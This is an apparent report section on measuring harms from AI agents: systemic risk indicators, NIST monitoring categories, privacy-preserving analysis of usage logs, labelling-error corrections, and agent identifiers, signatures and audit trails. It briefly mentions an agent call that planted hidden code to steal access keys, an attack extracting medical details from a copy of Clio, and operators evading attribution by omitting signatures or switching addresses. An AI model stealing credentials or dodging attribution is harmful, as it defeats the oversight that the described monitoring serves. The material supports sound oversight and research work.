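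Failures are even harder to measure for agents that handle money, because some come from deliberate attacks. Forgers do not report how many invoices they send, and their failed attempts may go unnoticed. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams with their method. If losses to forged invoices fell, the agents might have improved, or the forgers might have moved to other targets.

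### Effects that no single session shows

Suppose a thousand people each ask an agent to get a table at the same restaurant, and every agent checks the booking page once a second. One agent gets the table and the others report that none is free. None of the thousand logs contains a failure, but people using the page by hand cannot get it to load. Measuring this kind of harm requires data about the whole service, such as the agents' share of requests and how long people wait.

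Stein proposes four indicators for finance in a study connected with the Bank of England's work on AI. The first is agents' share of all transactions. A bank could easily calculate this share if its records showed which payments agents had ordered, but current records do not. The number of published MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) with payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but a published server may never have been used to move money.

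The second indicator is how concentrated agents' transactions are in particular parts of a market or at particular times. Agents that make a small share of a day's trades could still make most of the trades in one cryptocurrency during one hour. The third is correlation, meaning whether agents buy, sell or withdraw at the same moments. If many agents moved savings out of the same bank in response to the same news, they could cause what researchers have called an "agent bank run". The fourth is early signs of stress in payment systems or markets that can be traced to agents. This is the hardest to measure, since markets also come under stress for other reasons. Stein does not say what level of any indicator would be dangerous, and leaves that to future models of each sector.

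Correlation between failures matters even when it leaves expected harm unchanged. Suppose 1,000 workshops each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €4,200 this month because their agent fails. The expected total is €4,200 whether or not the agents fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more losses is about one in ten million. If the agents all run on one model and fail only when a faulty update makes them all fail, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 workshops lose money, a total of €4.2 million. A loss that large might bankrupt an insurer that could easily pay for one €4,200 loss a month.

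The market is already concentrated enough for one provider's failure to matter. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. That share does not measure how much money or critical work depends on each provider, or how many deployments would fail in the same way. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask hosts for the volume of model use in each sector and the number of minutes per month that a model is unavailable. Together, these figures would indicate which industries would stop working if one provider did. Hosts may resist because the sector figures could reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

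Stein also warns that agents with browser or telephone tools could flood government websites and emergency lines built for people, but describes such system-wide risks as mostly theoretical so far. This is a reason to start measuring early, because it will be hard to work out how much delay agents added to an emergency line without a record of its waiting times from before they began to call.

### The six NIST categories

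Rao and colleagues sort measurements into six categories, based on the question an organisation wants to answer about its own system. The examples below apply these categories to the accounts agent.

| Category | Question | Possible measurement for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of invoices paid correctly, month by month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours in which the agent could not reach the bank |
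| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of summaries that bookkeepers read and understand |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Share of planted forgeries that the agent pays |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Payments made without a required approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Changes in bookkeepers' jobs and in how soon suppliers get paid |

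The categories come from three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 and from a review of 87 papers. The workshop participants included federal officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. Two reviewers sorted their statements by theme, and the team did the same with passages from the papers. The categories show what specialists thought worth monitoring and include no measurements of deployed systems. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, an agent that pays a forged invoice has a security problem and arguably a functionality problem.

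Large-scale impacts are hard to define, partly because nobody has settled what would count as a good impact. Workshop participants asked how to define impact at all, and according to the literature, assessments of AI's effect on well-being are relatively new. Incident records are also poorly suited to measuring these impacts, because each record covers one event, while a harm may be spread over thousands of people and be invisible in any single case. If agents led small firms to pay their suppliers two days later on average, no supplier would have an incident to report.

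The participants also raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. For agents, this would mean measuring the tool calls and response times recorded in logs and neglecting suppliers, who don't appear there. Another worry was Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistic stops being a reliable guide once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, Stein and colleagues note that companies required to publish how many accounts they close for misuse have a reason to detect less of it.

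### Benefits, and who decides what counts as one

Benefits can be estimated through the same chain, with successes in place of failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the accounts agent saves one minute of work per invoice and that an hour of a bookkeeper's time costs €30. The agent then saves €500,000 on a million invoices, far more than the €5,200 of expected harm. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis should subtract the harm an AI system prevents, such as the forged invoices a tired bookkeeper would have paid. Estimating this prevented harm requires comparing the agent's work with similar work done without it.

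The €500,000 is a gain for the owners of the workshops, but a bookkeeper paid by the hour may lose income for each minute saved. Insurers already separate losses to the policyholder from losses to outsiders who may sue, as Trout and colleagues explain, and a measure of benefits needs a similar division. Suppose a workshop tells its agent to pay every bill on the last day the contract allows. If the agent does so, it has succeeded by the user's standard, but the timber merchant waits three weeks longer for its money.

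Letting users judge the outcome has two problems, although they know what they wanted and a deployer can easily ask them. Surveys are unreliable even as a measure of users' views because, as a participant in the NIST workshops warned, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. More seriously, the merchant never sees the survey. NIST's own standard, human flourishing, is broad enough to include the merchant but does not show how to decide between the merchant and the workshop. The NIST participants asked how to bring public input into monitoring and how to tell whether some groups suffer more than others, and Rao and colleagues record these as unsolved problems.

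*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people who never chose to use an agent should be able to challenge what it did without access to the user's software. Such a channel would give the merchant a say and produce data on harms that deployers cannot see. It would miss everyone who does not know that an agent was involved, so surveys of suppliers and workers would still be necessary. Reporting gains and losses separately for owners, employees and suppliers would at least avoid hiding the disagreement in a single total. Anyone who wants such a total has to decide how many saved minutes make up for one unpaid bill, and should publish that choice with it.

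## How AI companies analyse their own usage records

Counting agents' actions, approvals and failures requires records of them, and model providers hold some of the largest collections. These are too large for people to read, and many of the records include medical, financial or business secrets. Several providers therefore use a language model to label the records, and they publish only totals. The labelling model's mistakes carry over into the totals, and the steps that protect privacy also remove unusual cases.

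### From an instruction to a percentage

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented system of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how the system turns conversations with the Claude chatbot into counts. Suppose the bookkeeper's instruction to pay the timber merchant passed through it.

Clio starts from a random sample, which leaves out most people's records. Anthropic also excludes some customers. The 2024 results cover only individual users, so the software company's accounts agent would not have appeared in them.

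A small, cheap model then reads each sampled record and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions are to omit private details. "Pay Brandt Timber's invoice 2291 for €4,200" might become "the user wants to pay a supplier's invoice". This removes the supplier's name but also the amount, which an analyst would need to judge the stakes.

Another model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into k groups. It picks k centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. From then on, analysts work only with groups, not single records. But each record can belong to only one group, even if the user asked for several unrelated things.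 About 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

Clio next drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts. If the software company were the only customer with an agent that pays timber merchants, Clio would drop a group for that task even if the agent had made a million payments. Readers can still work out small numbers by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show "low" frustration and 29% "medium", so the remaining conversation must be "high".

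A larger model then writes a title and a short description for each group, based on a sample of its members. Another automated check removes any group whose description still contains private information. The analyst receives a label such as "Process and pay supplier invoices", with a count.

To test these protections, Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated privacy checker on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, in 1.5% of the summaries and in none of the final group descriptions. In 2026, privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish, but could not. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) nevertheless extracted medical details from invented chats in a local copy of Clio. Their paper, *CLIOPATRA*, argues that the Imperial audit does not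 rule out their attack.

*Urania* (2025) introduced Google's method, which has a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any published result only by a limited factor. In the simplest version, the factor is e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection; at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.1. The guarantee holds even if a model fails to remove a name. Google used the method in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) to study requests to its image generator without viewing individual images or conversations. Because differential privacy prevents results that depend on a single record, the method could not reveal one disastrous payment either.

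For its own safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This is how it found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules. The company can therefore look for some kinds of misuse that its published summaries would leave out.

### Nearly a million tool calls

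Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy applied this approach to agents. Claude labelled a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, using the developer's instructions and the conversation up to each call. The study also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could time whole turns and observe approvals and interruptions.

| Measurement | Result | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
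| Length of the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns | At least about 25 minutes in October 2025, over 45 minutes in January 2026 | Turn | Elapsed time |
| Automatic approval of all actions | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Session | Product data |
| Interruption by the user | 5% after around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | Turn | Product data |
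| At least one apparent safeguard | 80% | API tool call | Claude's label |
| Apparent human involvement | 73% | API tool call | Claude's label |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% | API tool call | Claude's label |

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds while the longest turns nearly doubled in length. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, and suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled within about a month. If most new users give the agent small jobs, the longest turns can get shorter without anyone changing their habits.

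The figures on approval and interruption are compatible. A new user who approves each action has little need to interrupt, whereas an experienced user may let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that they may be attempting harder tasks. The automatic-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, in which case the rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% partly reflects who kept using it.

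The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of failures. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Claude Code also stopped itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude read the sessions and assigned the reasons for both the interruptions and the stops.

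Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement in API calls as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it found no human involved. For example, a transcript may contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating that person's message. Such errors inflate the 73% figure. If a tenth of the calls counted in it were misclassified, the true share would be about 66%. Anthropic also treats the 80% figure for safeguards as an upper bound on the share of calls with direct human oversight.

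The 73% is an upper limit only on human involvement that appears in the record. Later checks by customers' staff, which Anthropic cannot see, could raise the true figure above 73%. The 73% may also include approvals that people gave without reading what they were approving.

The 0.8% of calls labelled irreversible comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample alone. Anthropic's example of an irreversible call is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. The study's labels cannot show how many of the 8,000 calls were mistakes, and its published findings include no failure rate for customers' agents. Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and the riskiest group averaged 6. Calls in that group planted hidden code to steal access keys, possibly as part of a test. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Anthropic advises using these scores only to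 compare actions with each other.

### Calls, sessions and tokens

Anthropic sampled by tool call, so sessions with more calls were more likely to appear in the sample. Suppose customers run 100 coding sessions of 200 calls each and 100 payment sessions of 5 calls each. Payments make up half the sessions but only 500 of the 20,500 calls, or 2.4%. If a person approved actions in every coding session and in no payment session, 97.6% of calls would have human involvement, although half the sessions had none.

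An analyst who knows the average length of each kind of session can undo the distortion. Let cₖ be the number of sampled calls for task k, and mₖ the average number of calls per session for that task. Then

share of sessions for task k = (cₖ / mₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (cⱼ / mⱼ)

In the example, 20,000 / 200 and 500 / 5 both equal 100, which restores the even split. Anthropic cannot make this correction for API calls because it cannot reliably join them into sessions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but if coding sessions involved ten times as many calls as other sessions, they would be only about 9% of all sessions.

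Calls are a reasonable measure of how much agents do, and sessions are a reasonable measure of how many jobs people give them. The same choice arises in analysing chat. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled Claude's replies, which gives longer conversations more weight, and sometimes sampled conversations directly, which weights them equally.

Agents can account for a small or large share of AI use, depending on whether a company counts users or output tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's data to compare Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, with ChatGPT on both measures. Over 28 days, fewer than 1% of active users on personal accounts used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of all output tokens on personal accounts. Among users at organisations, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced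 63.3% of output tokens.

### When most alarms are false

Clio labels topics fairly accurately. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio labelled 94% of them correctly. On a second set about harmful subjects, it labelled 84% correctly. Errors of this size make little difference to the count for a common activity such as coding, but mislabelled conversations can outnumber the real cases of a rare one.

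Suppose a model labels a million tool calls, and one in 1,000 does something the user did not authorise. The model flags 90% of the unauthorised calls (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the authorised ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 unauthorised calls and 9,990 of the 999,000 authorised ones. Only about 8% of these 10,890 flags are correct, and counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

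If the error rates are known, they can be used to correct the total. Let p be the true rate, q the share of calls flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged share consists of correct and false alarms:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for errors in medical tests.

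The correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. With the same 10,890 alarms, an assumed specificity of 98.95% gives a failure rate of 0.04%, and one of 99.05% gives 0.16%. People would have to check about 150,000 good calls to estimate specificity to within 0.05 percentage points. Checking 1,000 of the alarms instead would be less work, and would put the share of correct alarms at about 8%, give or take 2 points. But it would not find the 100 bad calls that the model missed among the 989,110 unflagged ones.

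This problem could affect Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions. Chance variation in a sample this large would move the figure by only about 0.02 percentage points, but labelling errors could move it much further. Claude's specificity must have been above 99%, because at 99% it would have labelled 1% of calls irreversible even if none were. At 99.5%, around 5,000 of the 8,000 calls labelled irreversible would be false alarms. Any irreversible calls that Claude missed would make the true number higher.

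Labelling errors can also create false differences between groups. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical in long jobs, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but labelling errors would also account for part of the gap if simple tasks more often consist of processing somebody's message, because Claude would then mistake that text for human supervision more often.

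Privacy rules make the labels difficult to check. Anthropic could not inspect the customer records behind its study by hand, so it validated the labels on internal data where possible. A labeller that works well on the company's own sessions may do worse on sessions from an accounts agent. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a similar problem in a pilot where three outside groups designed questions for Claude to answer about users' conversations. The groups first tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic.

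The wording of a question can also lead the model to report problems that are not in the records. If an analyst asks what went wrong in each session, the model will name something every time, however trivial. Anthropic therefore recommends letting the model answer that nothing notable happened. It also warns that Clio's instructions favour group descriptions that clearly name harm, and that two runs on the same data produce different groups. It recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is. The published accuracy figures cover only topics, so they do not show how accurate Clio is at labels that judge a model's conduct.

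### Other companies' figures

Perplexity, an AI search company, has published figures on the agent built into its web browser, Comet. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet. Productivity and learning together accounted for 57% of requests to the agent. Software engineering's share of Anthropic's tool calls gives a very different impression, but people use browsers and APIs for different work. Perplexity also counted requests rather than tool calls, so each request counted once, however many steps it took.

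OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many companies, so unlike a single model provider, it can compare which models people choose for which tasks and how they respond to prices. But developers who are content with one provider have less reason to use it. Stein reports that half of OpenRouter's usage is in the US, and cautions that existing studies rely on US-based platforms and offer little evidence about Chinese ones.

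OpenAI's study of ChatGPT left out business, education and API traffic, as well as users who had opted out of training, according to The Decoder. It also left out deleted and banned accounts. Removing those accounts makes sense for a study of ordinary use, but it excludes many of the people most likely to have misused the product, so researchers can't use the results to estimate how common misuse is.

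The Codex study is closer to agents' work. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold, although an automated system estimated those hours. Each week, more than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point. Turn length doesn't reflect growth in parallel use, because when three one-hour turns run at the same time, each still lasts one hour.

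Johnston and colleagues also show that the product a person uses is only a rough guide to agent activity. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool. Counting Codex users as agent users would include some people who only asked questions and leave out many ChatGPT users whose requests led to actions. Like Anthropic, OpenAI tested a classifier on its own employees. The classifier labelled more than 90% of a small sample of engineers as developers, but this does not show how well it identifies people in other occupations.

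Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Because Anthropic knows how many people and sessions are in this sample, it can check whether a few heavy users account for a result. But adding this sample to OpenAI's or Perplexity's figures would mix counts of sessions with counts of users and requests.

### The companies choose what to publish

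In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, researchers told Guo that AI companies publish only the data they want others to see, and Anka Reuel of Stanford University said that no independent source can corroborate that data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points to recent usage reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that do not mention erotic content, although other evidence leaves little doubt that people use chatbots for it. The companies may have counted such conversations under a broader heading. Anthropic's original Clio paper did discuss sexual role-play, and it disclosed that the company's safety classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

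For agents, which topics a company chooses to report on matters more than any single omission. Perplexity published data on who uses Comet and for what, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' documented safety features, found no safety evaluations specific to Comet as an agent and no third-party testing. Readers can learn that Comet is popular for productivity tasks, but not how often it does something its user did not want.

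Anthropic also argues from its study that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, because experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. The company sells agents, so it stands to gain if regulators agree. It may still be right, but the study shows only that experienced users supervise differently. Anthropic has not published a comparison of failures under the two styles, which would be needed to show that experienced users supervise just as effectively.

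The companies' defenders can reply that nobody else has comparable data. Reuel's own project, the AI Observatory, combines seven earlier datasets, for a total of 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on a larger independent source, the chat histories of 2,626 paid volunteers in the US, with more than 1.1 million prompts. Both consist of chats that people agreed to share, not records of what agents did in customers' systems. SWE-chat, which Johnston and colleagues mention, is a partial exception because it contains real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. Researchers could use it to test some claims about coding, but none about payments.

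This reply is a good reason to use the companies' figures, but not to trust them all equally. A company would have to falsify its data to misreport the length of a turn, but it can change how many records receive a label by rewording the labelling question. Large changes within one product are also more believable than estimates of how often a rare event occurs, provided the labelling method stayed the same and the mix of users did not change much. The objection is strongest for questions that the companies have not tried to answer publicly, such as how often agents exceed their instructions. Companies also have a commercial motive to publish less than they know, since usage data can help competitors, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

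A company could make its totals easier to check, without releasing any conversations, by publishing its labeller's sensitivity and specificity, which customers it left out, and the share of activity in the groups it suppressed. Anthropic disclosed a similar share for the data it gave the outside organisations in its pilot, where the groups that its staff redacted or removed by hand covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. Readers could use an equivalent figure for automatic suppression to see how much agent activity is too unusual to appear in the published results.

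## Identifiers and activity logs that link an action to an agent

When a timber merchant complains that a workshop never paid it €4,200, an investigator needs the records of that payment, because published totals cannot settle a dispute over a single transaction. The model provider or host has records of the requests, the software company of the workflow, and the bank of the transfer. Often no field has the same value in all three sets of records.

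### Joining three records of one payment

A key is a value that appears in two sets of records and lets someone match them. The table lists the information each party would ordinarily have about the payment and what could serve as a key.

| Field | Model provider | Software company | Bank | Possible key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The software company's account, the model's name | The agent's name and version | Nothing, if the agent uses the workshop's login | An agent identifier sent with the transfer |
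| Session | Five separate requests | One session number | One connection | A session reference sent to both other parties |
| Authorising person | Usually nobody | The bookkeeper's user account | The account holder | A credential that names both the bookkeeper and the agent |
| Tool | The call that the model requested | The call that the software ran | The order that arrived | The number of the tool call |
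| Time | Arrival of each request | Start and end of each step | Arrival of the order, departure of the money | Times from synchronised clocks |
| Result | What the software reported back | The bank's reply | Whether the transfer went through or came back | The bank's transaction reference |

The software company could link all three records without a new standard. Model providers commonly return an identifier with each response, and banks return a reference for each transfer. If the company stores both next to its own session number, anyone who starts from its log can find the other two records. A fraud officer starting from the bank's record would have a much harder time, because the transfer doesn't show that an agent ordered it or which company to ask.

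Matching on time alone rarely works. Suppose the accounts agent makes a million payments a month, all within 160 working hours. That is about 100 a minute, so if the two companies' clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, each transfer has about 100 candidates. The amount and the recipient's account number would normally reduce these to one. The provider could also search for the criminal's account number, which appears in the model's tool call, if it still has the text. Many other actions leave nothing so distinctive. For example, an agent that reloads a restaurant's booking page leaves little more than times and internet addresses.

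### Three measures and their cost in privacy

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined three ways to make it easier to link an action to an agent: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They present a range of options for each but do not call for immediate adoption.

| Measure | Less intrusive | More intrusive | What it reveals | Who would run it |
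|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A mark that some agent was involved | A unique label for one running agent, with details of its user, tools and goals | Whether an agent acted; with a unique label, which one and for whom | Developers and deployers create it, and receiving services read it |
| Real-time monitoring | Automatic checks against fixed rules, with nothing stored | Checks that combine the activity of many agents | Breaches and anomalies as they happen | Deployer, receiving service |
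| Activity log | Summaries, or a sample of actions | Every input, action and result in full | The steps that led to an outcome | Deployer, receiving service |

A mark showing only that an agent was involved would let a bank calculate agents' share of its transfers, which is the first of Stein's indicators for finance. It would not help the merchant, who needs a unique label. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" to the label, with information such as test results, past incidents, permissions and the people responsible. A bank could then refuse orders from agents that don't meet its security requirements. The designer also has to decide who sees the label. For example, the bank might see it on the transfer while the merchant receives an unmarked email.

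Real-time monitoring could have prevented the loss. The software company could pause any payment to a known supplier whose account number has changed and ask the bookkeeper to confirm it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a filter that deletes harmful messages in a chat application without anyone keeping the chats. Some businesses that refuse logging accept monitoring that doesn't store their activity. But the check has to give a result immediately, so it works best for clear rules written in advance. It also produces poor statistics unless the company counts the payments it checked as well as the alerts. Detecting a run on a bank by many agents would require checks that combine their activity.

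Investigators can use activity logs to answer questions that nobody thought of beforehand. Chan and colleagues expect deployers' logs to show how a tool affected an agent's behaviour, and receiving services' logs to show more of the tool's own effects. Investigating harms that develop slowly requires keeping logs for a long time, possibly after the agent has stopped running. If one agent takes over another's memory and task, investigators may need to combine the two agents' logs.

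Their general advice is to collect more detail where the risk is higher, as judged by test results or by the field the agent works in. This is sensible, but a deployer that classes its agent as low-risk will then have few records that could show that the classification is wrong.

### The technical standards in late 2026

OAuth is an established standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account held elsewhere without handing over a password. The workshop would log in to its bank and permit the accounts agent to make payments. The bank would then issue a token, a string that the agent's software sends with each order. The bank's log could tie each transfer to both the workshop and the software company. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as MCP's main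 method of authorising agents.

How much a token identifies depends on how the bank issues it. A token that lasts a year and covers every session doesn't identify the session or the bookkeeper. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary long-lived token can use it. NIST points to several extensions, including one that ties a token to a secret key, so that a copy is useless without the key, and another that allows much narrower permissions. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, would carry the original permission along a chain of programs and narrow it as one program delegates to the next. Even a narrow permission is limited evidence of what the bookkeeper intended if she approved it without reading it.

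Websites need a way to recognise agents they have no prior arrangement with. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, proposes that agents sign their requests. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes the public key at a web address and uses the private key to sign each request. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and logs the address as the agent's identifier. Anyone can copy the name that a program already sends with each request, but forging the signature would require the private key.

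A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. It does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether its user authorised the action. The simplest form of signature works for any page on the same site until it expires, so someone who intercepts it can reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. This form also leaves out the body of the request, where a payment form would normally put the amount and the recipient. A bank would have to require a signed digest of the body (a short code computed from its contents) before treating the signature as evidence that the agent ordered a particular transfer.

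Inside the software company, the usual tool is a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, gives the whole job one number and each step, called a span, its own. Each span also records the number of its parent, the step that started it. The bookkeeper's instruction would be the parent of the four tool calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar records for calls between agents, adding the identities of both agents, the permissions, the time and the outcome. Its text also recommends logging the token used, but its sample record includes only the permissions, which is safer because NIST reports that credentials often lie unprotected in logs. For the trace to reach the bank, the software company would have to send the job's number with the transfer, and the bank would have to store it. The number doesn't prove who sent it, so a token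 or signature would have to accompany it.

NIST's project on agent identity is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie their actions to a person's authorisation. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). The first phase covers agents inside businesses and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, the ones a bank or website most needs help with. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on credentials that bind an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as early too.

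*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for credentials that expire, cover limited actions and cannot pass from one agent to another. It also calls for deployers to confirm an agent's credentials again when its underlying model changes. Researchers measuring an agent's effects need a record of that change too, because if the identifier stays the same through a model update, the failures of two different systems are recorded under it.

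There is little evidence on adoption. Six hundred responses indicate interest but don't measure use. Meunier and Major state that most web requests carry no signature, but that includes requests from people's own browsers, so it doesn't give the share of agents that sign. The draft allows for an older format that existing deployments still send, so some agents already sign. For logs, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires a record of the full chain of an agent's actions, though this applies only to companies that seek certification.

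### Missing and stolen identifiers

Signatures make it hard to impersonate an honest agent, but a dishonest operator can leave its requests unsigned or abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this limitation, since their protocol is for operators that want websites to recognise them. They also warn websites not to treat a missing signature as evidence of a person, an agent or an attempt to hide.

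A count of labelled actions gives only a minimum for agent activity, because agents may leave some of their actions unlabelled. Suppose 2% of a bank's transfers carry an agent identifier, and agents attach one to a fraction c of the transfers they order. Agents' share of all transfers is 2% ÷ c, which is 4% if they label half of their transfers and 20% if they label a tenth. The bank cannot work out c from its own log. Failure rates among labelled agents may also misrepresent agents as a whole, because operators that use identifiers are probably more careful than those that don't.

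Chan and colleagues suggest that services could refuse orders from agents without identifiers. This would increase the use of identifiers, but it could also push users towards a few approved deployers, which may monitor them excessively. They propose limiting the rule to high-risk services and offering free certificates, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does for websites. Payments would suit this rule because banks already check their customers' credentials and the cost of a mistake is high.

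A stolen key or token creates the opposite error, because the bank's log then attributes a thief's transfers to the agent. Meunier and Major's draft provides no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the published list, but each website may keep accepting it until the site next refreshes its copy of the list. Comparing the bank's log with the software company's would help. If the bank recorded a transfer under the agent's identifier and the software company has no matching session, either someone stole the credential or the company's log is incomplete.

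The company also has a motive to alter its log once a customer complains. It can make later changes detectable by storing in each entry a digest of the previous one and regularly giving the latest digest to an outsider. If someone then changed an old entry, the digests would no longer match. This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start, so the bank's separate record remains valuable.

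### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the software company splits the work among three agents that read, approve and pay invoices. The bank deals only with the paying agent, although the mistake may have begun when the reading agent accepted a forged document. If each agent's log records the step that called it, an investigator can trace the payment back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that identifiers should distinguish individual running copies. If ten copies of the paying agent share one name, nobody can tell which one made the transfer. In 2024, Chan and colleagues pointed out that there was no method for determining when an agent had created another agent.

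A single company can require all its agents to use the same log. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that open networks, where agents from different companies interact, have no central view, and calls for shared infrastructure to trace actions across organisations. If each handover between agents preserves the session reference 95% of the time, independently of the others, the reference survives five handovers 77% of the time and ten handovers 60%. A study limited to traceable failures would therefore include too few long chains of handovers, which may be the most likely to go wrong.

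Several companies can sign the same request under Meunier and Major's draft, and a later signature can cover an earlier one. This preserves evidence of who handled the request, but the signatures do not express permission to delegate it. Permission can also become outdated. The Singapore document asks organisations to decide in advance whether a credential should expire, transfer or need fresh approval when an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. Otherwise an agent that pays monthly bills might keep paying them in the name of a bookkeeper who has left the firm.

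*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning responsibility to specific roles in advance, so that accountability does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. That could get the merchant paid sooner, but researchers would still need the trace to learn which agent failed.

### Ordinary browsers and private hardware

An agent can also run on the bookkeeper's laptop, log in to the bank's website with her password and click the same buttons she would. The bank's log then shows its usual customer. NIST reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents, and that consumer services may struggle to tell agents from people. Chan and colleagues consider tests that separate people from software, and identity checks for high-risk actions. An identity check would confirm that the account belongs to the workshop, which the bank already knows, but not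 who or what clicked the buttons. The agent's maker could have the agent sign its requests, since the IETF draft covers automated browsers, but the draft doesn't require this.

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no identifier. A service places a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in text that the agent is about to read. The agent's software passes the text to the model, so the string ends up in the model provider's log. An authorised body gives the provider the string and a narrow time window, and the provider searches only sessions active in that window. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the agent's operator is not trying to avoid it.

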